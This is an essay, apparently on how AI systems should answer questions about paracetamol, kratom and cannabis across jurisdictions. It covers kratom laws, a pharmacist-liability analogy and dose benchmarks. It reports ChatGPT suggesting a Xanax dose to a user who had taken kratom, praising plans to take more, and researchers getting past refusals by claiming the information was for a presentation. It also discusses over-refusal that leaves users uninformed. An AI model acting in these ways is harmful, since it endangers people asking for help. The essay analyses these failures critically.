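Agencies can also change position faster than the evidence does. In 2015 the FDA called the evidence on ADHD inconclusive. Kenvue told the FDA that the agency had found no support for causation "as recently as August" 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Tylenol Maker Goes On Offensive, Says Autism Warning Shouldn't Be On Label*. A manufacturer's account of its regulator deserves some suspicion, but the FDA didn't claim in its September release that causation had been shown either. When an agency changes its advice,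 an assistant should look for a new study or legal test behind the change, and tell the user if it finds neither.

Court rulings can also sound like official conclusions about a substance. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived hundreds of lawsuits claiming that Kenvue hid a risk of autism from taking Tylenol. The Straits Times' *US appeals court revives hundreds of private lawsuits linking Tylenol to autism* (2026) reports that the judges thought a lower court had "overstepped its gatekeeping function" by excluding three expert witnesses. The ruling was about which experts a court may hear, so an assistant would be wrong to present it as a finding that Tylenol causes autism.

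Governments can put pressure on AI developers through purchasing, regulation and investigations. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. Texas later sued the makers of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, over an alleged link to autism. There is no public sign that any government has pressed a developer to change its chatbot's answers about paracetamol, but a company with large federal contracts might soften them without being asked.

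Outsiders could detect this by asking the major assistants the same hundred health questions every week and keeping the answers. A change that followed a minister's speech, with no new evidence, would be suspicious. Nobody seems to have published such a test for paracetamol, so we don't know what chatbots told pregnant women in the week of the announcement. HIFA's *What should pregnant women know about autism and paracetamol use during pregnancy?* (2025) records members of a health-information forum already discussing AI's role three days after it.

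These problems are more serious when an assistant has many users. Suppose a million women ask about paracetamol, and any adviser has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If each woman asks a different doctor and the doctors err independently, about 50,000 women get bad advice, give or take a few hundred. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, the expected number is still 50,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all million get bad advice. The error would also be harder to notice, because a friend who checked with the same assistant would get the same wrong answer. A lobbyist or minister who wants to influence the women has only one default to change. An assistant with a billion users therefore needs outside checks on its default, even if that default is more accurate than the average doctor.

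### Whether an assistant may contradict an elected government's agency

The best argument for deferring to national authorities is their legitimacy. Parliaments created these agencies, courts can review their decisions, and voters can remove the governments that run them. If an AI company in San Francisco tells women in Ohio or Thailand that their health authority is wrong, it takes over part of a public function without any of those controls. This argument is stronger when the agency has made a value judgement, such as how much certainty to require before warning people, because a company has no better claim than a government to make that choice for a whole country.

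The usual reply is that reporting evidence doesn't override anyone. The FDA keeps its legal power over Tylenol's label whatever a chatbot says, but it can't decide by order whether the drug causes autism. Doctors, journalists and medical societies regularly contradict agencies, and voters need them to, because voters can't hold a government to account for bad health advice if they never find out that it was bad.

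This reply works well for factual claims. On paracetamol it is nearly decisive, because the FDA commissioner said that "the choice still belongs with parents", and an assistant that describes the sibling studies is helping them choose. The reply works less well when an assistant goes beyond the evidence and tells people to ignore their government. It is also too easy for a company whose product reaches hundreds of millions of people a week to say that it is only providing information, because the order in which an assistant presents facts, and which ones it leaves out, can change what people do as effectively as a direct instruction.

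Developers can partly answer the objection by publishing how their assistants choose between authorities and by having them always report the position of the user's own health authority, even when the evidence points against it. Users can then see the disagreement and decide whom to trust.

### Using different authorities for different parts of the answer

The assistant should apply different rules to different parts of an answer, because none of the five works for all of it. It should base claims about what a substance does on the evidence, and treat official reviews as informed readings of that evidence. Professional bodies are usually the best source on how to treat a patient. On approved products, labels and doses, the assistant should follow the national authority. Where authorities differ because they disagree about which mistakes are worse, it should explain the choice and leave it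 to the user.

For the woman in Ohio, the result might be:

> Yes, you can take acetaminophen (Tylenol) for the fever. It's best to use the lowest dose that works, for as short a time as you can, and to check that any cold medicine you're taking doesn't contain it too. It's important not to switch to ibuprofen or aspirin unless your doctor tells you to. It's also important to call your doctor or midwife today, because a fever in pregnancy can harm the baby and may be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. In 2025 the FDA started to add a warning about Tylenol and autism, but it said nobody had shown that the drug is the cause. Most large studies that compared siblings found no link, though they can't rule out a very small effect.

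The answer includes the FDA's position but puts it second because it shouldn't delay treatment. A user in Leeds wouldn't need to hear about the FDA unless she had asked about autism.

Under the same approach, an assistant would defer more to official bodies on kratom, because it has no studies of millions of users to weigh against the FDA's warning and no broad agreement among medical societies to rely on.

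## How local law should enter the answer

Local law affects an answer about kratom in two ways. Users need to know the law, because an arrest, a lost job or deportation can do more harm than the drug. The law also limits what the assistant will help with, since developers don't want their products helping people commit crimes. An assistant can easily confuse the two. If it won't discuss kratom with someone in Kansas because the drug is illegal there, it withholds legal information that person needs.

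The legal risk can depend on details that few users would think to mention, such as immigration status or military service. Non-citizens in the United States can face deportation for a drug conviction. In *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), a Kansas case, the Supreme Court held that a state conviction has this effect only if it involves a drug that federal law also controls. A Kansas conviction for ordinary kratom leaf therefore probably wouldn't trigger the rule, but one for 7-OH tablets could from 9 December 2026. An assistant can explain this in a sentence and tell the user to see an immigration lawyer. It should warn soldiers that the US armed forces ban kratom even where civilians can buy it.

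### Why legal status says little about safety

Shops in Kansas sold kratom legally throughout 2025. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas' kratom ban begins July 1* (2026), emergency departments in the state recorded 164 kratom-related visits that year, up from around 50 in 2024. Of the 2025 records, 53 per cent mentioned withdrawal symptoms and 7 per cent mentioned overdose. Some of the rise may be due to staff asking about kratom more often, but legal products did send people to hospital.

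The ban isn't good evidence of danger either. The Kansas Governor's Office's *Governor Kelly Signs Bipartisan Bill Banning Kratom Products* (2026) quotes Laura Kelly as saying it was "wise to safeguard the health of Kansans" until good scientific reviews found benefits and minimal risks. Kelly was describing a low threshold for a ban, not a new finding about kratom. She also said the FDA was determining whether kratom works for certain conditions. But no company is known to have applied for approval, so the review she is waiting for may never happen, and the ban could last for decades without anyone learning more about kratom.

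A user can learn little about a substance's danger from its legal status, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose governments ban 60 per cent of seriously dangerous substances and 30 per cent of milder ones, and decide independently. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a substance is seriously dangerous (odds of 1 to 4) should double those odds on hearing that one government has banned it, which gives 33 per cent. On hearing that another government allows it, they should multiply the odds by 0.4/0.7, which gives 22 per cent, close to where they started. The percentages are invented, but a user who knows that Kansas bans kratom and Thailand allows it is in much the same position.

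### Finding out where the user is

The assistant needs to know where the user is and, if they are travelling, where they are going. It can ask, or it can infer this from an IP address, a stored memory or something the user has mentioned.

It's usually better to ask where the user is. The state or country is enough, and the assistant can explain that the law depends on it. It can also give a conditional answer, such as "It's a crime to possess kratom in Kansas and Tennessee, but not in every state. Which state are you in?" The user then learns something useful even if they don't reply.

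An assistant that infers a user's location without saying so puts the user's privacy at risk. If a company links a question about kratom to an address in Kansas, it has a record that somebody there may have committed a crime. Prosecutors use such records. In October 2025, they cited a suspect's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

The inference about a user's location can also be wrong. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so a person in Singapore may appear to be in Amsterdam. People probably use VPNs more where governments censor the internet or punish drug use heavily, so guesses about location may fail most often where a mistake would harm the user most. A stored memory can also mislead if it lists the user's home as Denver while they are in an airport in Dubai.

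If the assistant infers a location, it should say so: "You seem to be in Kansas. If that's right, possessing kratom is a crime." It should give this warning even when it is far from certain. If wrongly telling someone that kratom is legal is 19 times as bad as warning someone needlessly, the decision threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. The assistant should therefore mention the ban if the chance that the user is in Kansas is even slightly higher than that.

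### Finding the law in force today

The assistant also has to find the current law, and Kansas shows how a careful search can still go wrong. The governor's announcement of 10 April 2026 says that House Bill 2365 puts "7-OH kratom related substances" in the state's Schedule I. Someone who read only that page could conclude that ordinary kratom leaf was still legal. But LegiScan's *KS SB430* (2026) shows that the governor approved a second bill on 27 April, which added mitragynine to the same schedule. The Lawrence newspaper attributes the whole ban to the House bill. Kansas Hospital Association's *Kratom Ban to Take Effect July 1* (2026) names both bills but misnumbers the first as 2635, so an assistant searching for that number would find the wrong bill.

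The assistant should use news reports to find a law, then read the law itself and check when it takes effect. The governor had signed both Kansas bills by the end of April, but possession remained legal there until 1 July.

In a country with several levels of government, an act is lawful only if every level allows it. Federal law doesn't control most kratom leaf, but Kansas does, so a person in Kansas can't lawfully possess it. California allows adults to possess cannabis, but federal law mostly doesn't. The assistant should give the law at both levels, since a user may read "federally legal" as "legal".

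Users may guess wrong about how officials enforce a law, which is a separate matter from what the law says. In Lawrence, the fine for a first or second conviction for simple marijuana possession in the city court is $1, and the county's district attorney doesn't file criminal cases for it. But the district attorney said there would be no such exception for kratom. In neighbouring Johnson County, the district attorney doesn't expect many new drug cases as long as businesses comply, according to the Johnson County Post's *JoCo officials cheer as state ban on kratom and 7-OH takes effect* (2026). An assistant can report these statements, but a prosecutor can change policy while the law stays the same.

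When the assistant describes the law, it should give a date, a source and any change it knows is coming. For example, it could say, "This was the law on 5 December 2026, according to the Kansas statute. New federal limits on 7-OH start on 9 December, but they won't make kratom legal in Kansas." If the assistant couldn't search, it should say when its information ends and tell the user to check with the state.

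### How well models compare jurisdictions

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can keep different countries' rules apart. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RegDivergence-101*, collected 101 pairs of statements about drug development, one from the FDA and one from the EMA on the same topic. A model had to decide whether the agencies agreed, diverged, or differed because one of them was silent on the point. For each category the researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's labels that were right) with recall *R* (the share of the true cases it found):

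F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 0.91 on agreement, 0.81 on divergence and 0.78 on silence, for an average of 0.83 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.91). An older kind of language software, which had no category for silence, scored 0.03 on the silence cases. Silence matters for kratom too, because an assistant that finds no law against it may have missed one, and so cannot conclude that the law allows it.

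Wu and colleagues also had the model reduce each statement to a short structured summary before comparing them, and the average fell to 0.66. In one pair, the FDA recommends following gene-therapy patients for 15 years, while the EMA decides the period case by case. The summaries recorded both as recommendations, and the model concluded that the agencies agreed. It detected the difference when given the full statements. An assistant comparing two kratom laws should read their full wording, since a summary may leave out a threshold or an age limit.

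The benchmark is small, and neither of the two people who labelled the pairs had formal credentials in regulatory affairs, though 59 of the pairs came from published comparisons by experts. The model also received both statements, so the test doesn't show whether it could have found them.

*Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, without search, on 11,444 multiple-choice questions about American and Chinese regulations. The models got between 83.2 and 86.4 per cent right. Each scored 4.4 to 9.0 percentage points lower on questions that compared the two countries than on questions about one country. Controlled substances were the hardest of the five main subjects for every model, with scores from 79 to 84 per cent.

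A traveller needs correct answers about two countries. If an assistant is right 84 per cent of the time about each, and its errors are independent, it will be right about both 71 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, because the questions cover matters such as storage, licences and quotas, which few travellers ask about, and because some of the answer key is wrong. Experts found material errors in 18 of 500 questions sampled from those that had passed an automatic check.

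Neither benchmark asks whether an ordinary person may possess a drug, and there seems to be no published test that does. The nearest evidence comes from general legal research. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, even though they searched legal databases. Current tools may be much better. Researchers could easily build a more useful test by asking assistants about ten substances in each of the 50 US states and repeating the 500 questions whenever a law changed.

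### Informing and facilitating

In 1996 California voters allowed seriously ill patients to use cannabis if a doctor recommended it. The federal government responded by threatening to revoke those doctors' registration to prescribe controlled medicines. Doctors and patients sued, and in *Conant v. Walters* (2002) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order blocking the policy.

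The judges distinguished recommending cannabis from helping a patient get it. A doctor could discuss its pros and cons and sincerely recommend it, even while expecting that the patient might buy it illegally. A doctor who prescribed or dispensed it, or who specifically intended to give the patient the means to obtain it, would break federal law. The government had argued that a recommendation leads to crime, but the court replied that a patient might instead join an approved trial or petition the government to change the law.

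In a separate opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski put more weight on patients' right to hear advice than on doctors' right to give it. He thought that if doctors kept quiet, few patients would give up cannabis and many more would take it without guidance, perhaps at the wrong dose. He also noted that doctors were easy to intimidate because they gained little from speaking candidly and could lose their careers for it. AI developers have a similar incentive. A company may face a lawsuit or bad press over an answer about drugs, but a refusal rarely harms the company, even when it leaves someone uninformed.

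FindLaw's *The Ninth Circuit on Free Speech, Federalism and Medicinal Marijuana* objected that governments have traditionally regulated what professionals may say in their work. On this view, a person may campaign for medical cannabis but has no right to recommend it as a doctor. The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that objection in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. With one dissent, the court held that the ban regulates speech by viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients, so it must meet a much stricter test than the lower courts had used. The court rejected the idea that professionals' speech gets less protection, but kept an exception for speech closely tied to a separate unlawful act. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other laws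 on medical practice.

Neither case involved a machine. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Kozinski's argument may apply to chatbots more easily than the majority's, because a user can have a right to receive information whether or not the chatbot has a right to speak.

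The distinction in *Conant* between informing and facilitating is still a good guide for assistants. An assistant informs when it tells a user in Kansas that possession is illegal, or that kratom can raise the level of their heart medicine, but it facilitates when it finds a seller who will post kratom to Kansas in plain packaging. The question "Where is it still legal?" is harder to classify. The answer is public and would help someone thinking of moving, so the assistant should give it. It should add that bringing kratom back to Kansas would be a crime, and it shouldn't plan the trip.

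OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter about stated intent. When a user says they intend to do something illicit, the model should refuse to help, "even if it would have provided the same information in a different context". It may still describe the possible consequences without judging the user. If the intention is unclear, the model should normally assume the best and answer, and it should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI has since rewritten the document, though Mowshowitz found the new version similar in practice.

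Suppose a user writes, "I know kratom is illegal here, but I'm going to keep taking it. Is it safe with my antidepressant?" The assistant should answer, because the reply may prevent a dangerous interaction and doesn't help the user get kratom. A strict reading of the rule might lead to a refusal, because the user plans to break the law, but the same document says that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

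Under a separate default for legal and medical advice, the model should give information, leave definitive advice to licensed professionals and include a short disclaimer. For example, it should tell a user that possessing kratom has been a crime in Kansas since 1 July, but leave advice on whether to plead guilty to the user's lawyer.

### When the law forbids safety information

An assistant that strictly deferred to local law would say only what that law allows. This works tolerably in Kansas, which bans the drug but not conversation about it. But Russia's 1998 law on narcotics also prohibits "propaganda", which includes spreading information about how to use drugs. In 2018 a Moscow court fined the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a health charity, 800,000 roubles over an article that told people who already used drugs how to reduce the harm. An assistant that followed this law strictly might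 have to withhold the same advice from someone about to take a dangerous combination.

Defenders of deference can reply that a foreign company has no democratic mandate to decide which of a country's drug laws count. OpenAI makes a related argument about its own models in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains that if OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

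The company also has its own legal duties. Courts can fine it, police can arrest its local staff, and a government can block the product. Users in that country would then lose all the product's other health information.

The argument from legitimacy is strong for laws on selling and possessing drugs, but weaker for laws that restrict information about them, because voters need that information to judge the policy. It is weaker still in Russia, where elections are not free. Even an elected government can overreach, as the United States did in *Conant*.

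Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model operates within local law, but if the law forces it to leave something out, it must tell the user in every affected response what kind of information is missing and why. This is much better than silent censorship, because the user knows to look elsewhere. OpenAI also says its models will still provide safety-critical information where that is needed to uphold its basic principles. But a company can't both keep that commitment and obey local law where the law forbids the safety information.

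The company should make that choice publicly for each country, not leave it to a model during a conversation. In every country, the assistant should at least explain how to recognise an overdose, when to call an ambulance and which combinations can kill. If a government forbids even that, the company should challenge the order and, if it loses, consider leaving the country. The right decision isn't obvious, because leaving would hurt other users, but someone who asks about a danger is worse off with an assistant that hides it than with no assistant.

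### The same question from Kansas, Bangkok and London

Suppose three people ask, "Is kratom leaf safe, and can I take it here?" All three should get the same account of the evidence:

> Heavy daily use of kratom leaf often leads to dependence. It can also injure the liver, which seems to be rare, though nobody knows how rare. It can raise the levels of some medicines. Do you take any? Nobody has studied the effects of long-term use well.

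The user in Kansas should then read:

> Buying, selling or possessing kratom, including plain leaf, has been illegal in Kansas since 1 July 2026. If you take it every day, I suggest talking to a doctor about how to stop. Withdrawal can start within 3 to 24 hours and may include sweating, vomiting, aches and poor sleep. A doctor can prescribe medicines that help. Street opioids and pills from a friend aren't safe replacements because they may contain fentanyl.

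The Kansas Hospital Association's *Kratom and 7-OH Ban Information and Resources* (2026) confirms that the ban covers possession and purchase as well as sale. Practical advice depends on the law as much as on the pharmacology. Before July, a daily user in Kansas could cut down slowly using kratom leaf from a shop, but now every purchase is a crime, so some people will stop suddenly. The hospital association also warned of overdoses among people who switch to other drugs. For a user in Lawrence, the assistant could add that vending machines at several sites give out free naloxone.

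The user in Bangkok needs to know something else:

> Adults can legally buy and use kratom leaf in Thailand, but shops may not sell it to anyone under 18 or to women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. I'd be careful with ready-made kratom drinks, because some people mix them with cough syrup, which can make them much more dangerous. I'd also advise against taking any leaf with you when you leave, because some countries, such as Malaysia, ban it.

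The warning about taking the substance out of the country matters most to tourists, who may assume that something they bought openly at a market is legal to carry across the border.

In London, the law treats buyers and sellers differently:

> In the UK it's illegal to sell or import kratom for its psychoactive effects, but simple possession generally isn't an offence. Ordering it from a foreign website counts as importing it, even for your own use. Giving some to a friend can count as supplying it. Because no one can lawfully sell it for this use, you have little assurance about what is in a packet.

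Only the legal and practical parts differ among the three answers. If the assistant had called kratom dangerous in Kansas and harmless in Bangkok, it would have treated local law as evidence of how safe kratom is.

### Carrying prescribed cannabis to Singapore

A traveller can face a far greater risk from the law than from the drug. Suppose a patient in Berlin has a prescription for 30 grams of cannabis flower a month and asks how to pack it for a holiday in Singapore. Singapore's law presumes that anyone with more than 15 grams of cannabis, half this patient's monthly supply, is trafficking it. Illegally importing even a smaller amount can bring at least five years in prison and caning, and importing more than 500 grams carries the death penalty.

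The patient may also have a certificate that lets people carry controlled medicines within Europe's Schengen area for up to 30 days. It has no force in Singapore, but someone who has used it in Spain and Italy might reasonably expect it to work elsewhere. The assistant should put the legal warning first:

> I advise against taking your cannabis to Singapore. A German prescription doesn't make it legal there, and you could go to prison for years, even if you are only changing planes. I also suggest checking your bags for leftover flower, oils and edibles. Well before you travel, your doctor can discuss another treatment and how to manage the change, which is safer than stopping suddenly on your own. If the replacement is also a controlled medicine, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority can tell you whether you need approval to bring it.

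The assistant can help the patient write to the authority or prepare questions for the doctor. It should refuse to suggest ways of getting cannabis past customs, which also protects the patient in this case. It should also ask about nationality, because Singapore prosecutes its citizens and permanent residents for using drugs abroad. A Singaporean living in Berlin could therefore be prosecuted on a visit home even if they bring no cannabis with them.

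## What to tell someone who will take the substance anyway

In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old student in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. He said he didn't want to overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give guidance on using substances and told him to see a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he wrote, and closed the tab. Eighteen months later he died after taking kratom, alcohol and the sedative Xanax.

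### What ChatGPT told Sam Nelson

Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to SFGATE, whose *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is the fullest public account of them. ChatGPT was still refusing his drug questions in April 2024, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), which summarises the family's legal complaint. The next month OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o. By December ChatGPT was listing the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In February 2025 it told Nelson that a high dose of Xanax wasn't safe with cannabis. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", ChatGPT suggested one.

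Just after midnight on 31 May 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom and asked whether Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose and offered to "troubleshoot further" if he still felt sick in an hour. His mother found him dead that afternoon. The toxicology report attributed his death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably slowed his breathing until it stopped.

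ChatGPT's condition made little sense, because kratom is itself a depressant and Nelson had just said he had taken a lot of it. The published extracts also include no question about whether he had been drinking. His blood alcohol was about one and a half times the legal limit for driving.

### What his parents allege and how OpenAI has responded

Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. They say OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and designed it to keep people talking. They want damages, a pause to ChatGPT Health and built-in refusals for questions about illicit drugs.

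Some of the public claims go further than the logs do. The lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, calls the suggested dose "unprompted" and quotes a lawyer who says ChatGPT didn't give "even the most basic warning". But Nelson had asked about Xanax, and ChatGPT did warn him. The complaint itself acknowledges a warning, according to Gizmodo's *Family sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT's advice led to son's overdose death*. It also alleges that ChatGPT never told him to get urgent medical help. (PPC Land gives the amount of kratom in milligrams where the logs have grams, a thousandfold error that an assistant could easily repeat.)

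Whether ChatGPT's answer caused Nelson's death is harder to establish. He might have taken the Xanax anyway, and his drinking had gone against part of the advice. SFGATE reports that he may also have taken 7-OH, since he began that conversation by asking about it. The answer was dangerous whatever he did next, but a court may need to settle these points to decide who is liable.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). SFGATE reports that the old version scored only 32 per cent on realistic health conversations in OpenAI's own test. Later models score much higher, but those scores don't show how they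 would handle ten hours of questions about mixing drugs.

No court is known to have ruled on the family's claims. In February 2026, before the family sued, a San Francisco court grouped twelve other cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. It's unclear whether the Nelson case is one of them.

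### Kratom alone and kratom with a sedative

Health authorities disagree about how dangerous kratom leaf is on its own, but they disagree much less about the danger of taking an opioid-like drug with a sedative or alcohol. Since August 2016, the FDA has required its strongest warning on opioid painkillers and on benzodiazepines, the family of sedatives that includes Xanax. The warning says that taking the two together can cause slow breathing, coma and death.

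Park and colleagues (2015) studied American veterans whose doctors had prescribed them opioids. Those who also had a current benzodiazepine prescription died of overdoses at nearly four times the rate of those who had never had one. Some of that difference probably reflects worse health among people who need both drugs. Kratom isn't a prescription opioid, but its compounds mitragynine and 7-OH act on the same receptors. Kratom also slows the enzyme that clears Xanax from the body, so it may make a dose of Xanax stronger or longer-lasting.

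Kratom's defenders often point out that nearly everyone who died with kratom in their blood had taken something else as well. This is also a good reason not to mix kratom with other substances.

An assistant can easily let uncertainty about kratom itself weaken its warning about combining kratom with other drugs, as in "Research on kratom is limited, so be cautious about combining it with Xanax." A better version is "Nobody knows exactly how risky kratom is on its own. Don't take it with Xanax, other sedatives, opioids or alcohol, because the mixture can stop your breathing."

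The second warning can be firm even though nobody has measured the risk. If dying is 100,000 times as bad as a night of nausea, skipping the Xanax is the better choice whenever taking it carries more than a 1 in 100,001 chance of death. The chance for someone who has taken a lot of kratom is unknown, but nobody could responsibly claim it is below that.

### Refusing, answering freely and reducing harm

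A developer could train its assistant to refuse questions about taking drugs, to answer them freely, or to answer with harm reduction.

The best argument for refusing is that chatbots make dangerous mistakes about drugs, and a refusal can't contain a wrong dose. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) asked addiction clinicians to rate answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 to questions from online recovery forums. The clinicians generally rated the answers highly, but some answers ignored signs of suicidal thinking, gave wrong emergency numbers or endorsed detoxing at home, which can be fatal for someone dependent on alcohol or benzodiazepines. Wang and colleagues (2025) built HRIPBench, a set of 2,160 questions on safety limits, quantities and drug combinations. Leading models tested on it still had trouble with accuracy and sometimes gave answers that could seriously harm people who use drugs. Both studies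 tested models that companies have since replaced.

The case against refusing is that people then turn to a worse source. Nelson's first conversation is an example, but one person's reaction isn't much evidence. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often the leading chatbots refuse ordinary questions about drug use, where people go after a refusal, or whether they come to more harm. The closest is a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 responses harmful. Its researchers often got past refusals by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend, which suggests that refusals were easy to avoid. But they had written the prompts to provoke bad answers, so the 53 per cent figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers ordinary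 questions.

A trial could fill this gap without putting anyone in more danger than they already face. Researchers could recruit adults who take kratom, show half of them a refusal and half a harm-reduction answer, and ask a week later what they had taken and who else they had asked.

Answering freely respects adults' right to decide for themselves, and much of the information is already on forums. According to the complaint, OpenAI's Model Spec required GPT-4o to "inform, not influence" on topics including drug use. That rule is reasonable for arguments about whether kratom should be legal, but it is a bad one for someone about to combine two drugs that slow breathing, who needs someone to talk them out of it.

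Nelson's logs also show how answering freely can turn into encouragement. ChatGPT helped him plan stronger trips on cough syrup and suggested music to go with them. When he proposed taking more the next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts". An assistant that helps someone take a larger dose increases the danger, even if it sounds supportive and calls this harm reduction.

There is much better evidence for harm reduction by people than by chatbots. Walley and colleagues (2013) studied Massachusetts communities where programmes taught people to recognise an overdose and gave them naloxone, the opioid antidote. Compared with communities with no enrolment, overdose death rates were 27 per cent lower where enrolment was modest and 46 per cent lower where it was high. After a supervised injection site opened in Vancouver, overdose deaths within 500 metres of it fell by 35 per cent,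 compared with 9 per cent in the rest of the city (Marshall and colleagues, 2011).

An assistant can copy only part of what these services do. The Massachusetts programmes handed out naloxone as well as advice, and the Vancouver site had nurses. An assistant can tell someone where to get naloxone and what failing breathing sounds like, but nobody has shown how many deaths that advice alone would prevent. Harm reduction still seems the best of the three policies, because it gives people like Nelson a reason to keep listening and still lets the assistant refuse the most dangerous requests.

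### DoseBench and questions about amounts

An assistant should usually refuse to recommend an amount, and a test on much simpler drugs shows why. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. Two people labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" using the limits on the packet, and agreed on 222 of them. "Ambiguous" was mainly for questions that left out something essential, such as the time of the previous dose. Eight models then answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer was used.

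The models answered between 45 and 62 per cent of the questions correctly, and always answering "no" would have scored 50 per cent. They approved between 14 and 61 per cent of the doses that the label prohibits. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely on this error. GPT-4o-mini scored 54 per cent and one of the Qwen models 53, but GPT-4o-mini approved 48 per cent of the prohibited doses and the Qwen model 14 per cent. In one case, GPT-4o-mini checked the daily total but missed that each single dose was too large.

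GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model, approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses and correctly rejected 55. It classified nearly all the others as ambiguous, although the label gave a clear answer. That is safer than "yes", but a person who already has the tablets needs to hear "no". The model gave the same answer in 94 per cent of repeated runs, so a user who asked again to check would usually have received the same wrong answer.

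Simple fixes helped only partly. When Kousar and colleagues told models to check the timing, the dose and any missing information, the models became more cautious but sometimes less accurate. Giving them the facts on the label improved accuracy but made them more likely to overlook missing information. Most of the eight models were small or old, so the best assistants of late 2026 would probably do better.

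Kratom is harder to advise on than paracetamol because it has no official dose for an assistant to check against. Two packets of the same weight can contain very different amounts of mitragynine and 7-OH. An assistant that suggests an amount is therefore guessing, even if its arithmetic is correct.

Nelson still deserved an answer to his first question, and ChatGPT could have given one without telling him how to get high. It could have said that no health authority has set a safe amount, that strength varies between packets, and that he should never take kratom while alone or mix it with alcohol, sedatives or opioids. It could also have described the signs of an overdose.

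### What the law expects of pharmacists

One legal argument for this policy, based on four American cases, is that courts already require something similar of pharmacists, who also give drug advice to people who will act on it.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a doctor prescribed migraine suppositories to be used every four hours, and the label gave no maximum. The patient took dozens and suffered toxic effects. A Pennsylvania court held that the pharmacist should have checked that she understood the limit or called the doctor. The jury put 65 per cent of the blame on the pharmacy. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the pharmacy's computer had a customer's allergy on record and flagged her new painkiller, but the pharmacist overrode the alert. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information must warn the patient or the doctor.

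In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous prescription when a customer keeps coming back unreasonably early. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), CVS had given a customer a short list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts held that if a pharmacy chooses to give such information, it must give it completely.

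These rulings are easy to apply to Nelson. He told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, and similar knowledge created a duty to warn in *Happel*. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that he had a "severe" substance use disorder, a pattern like the one in *Hooks*. A warning followed by a suggested dose resembles the list in *Cottam*, because it implies that someone has already allowed for the danger.

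On this argument, these duties lead to five principles for chatbots. They should refuse requests that carry an acute risk, such as how to take a dangerous combination, without refusing to discuss the whole subject. Their information should be accurate and come from reliable pharmacological sources. They should warn users without judging them and direct them towards care. Companies should keep no more data than safety requires, and chatbots should be open about their limits.

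These are sensible principles, but the cases don't require companies to adopt them. Each ruling binds only one state, and no court has yet extended any of them to a chatbot. Unlike a pharmacist, a chatbot has no licence and can't withhold the drug. *Cottam* may even encourage refusals, since a company that volunteers no information has less to get wrong.

Two of the five principles also conflict. *Hooks* would require an assistant to notice when a user's drug use is getting worse, which means remembering earlier conversations, and a company that keeps little data can't offer that. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to track everything relevant within a conversation and store information about drug use in long-term memory only if the user agrees.

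### Whether a chatbot can do this safely

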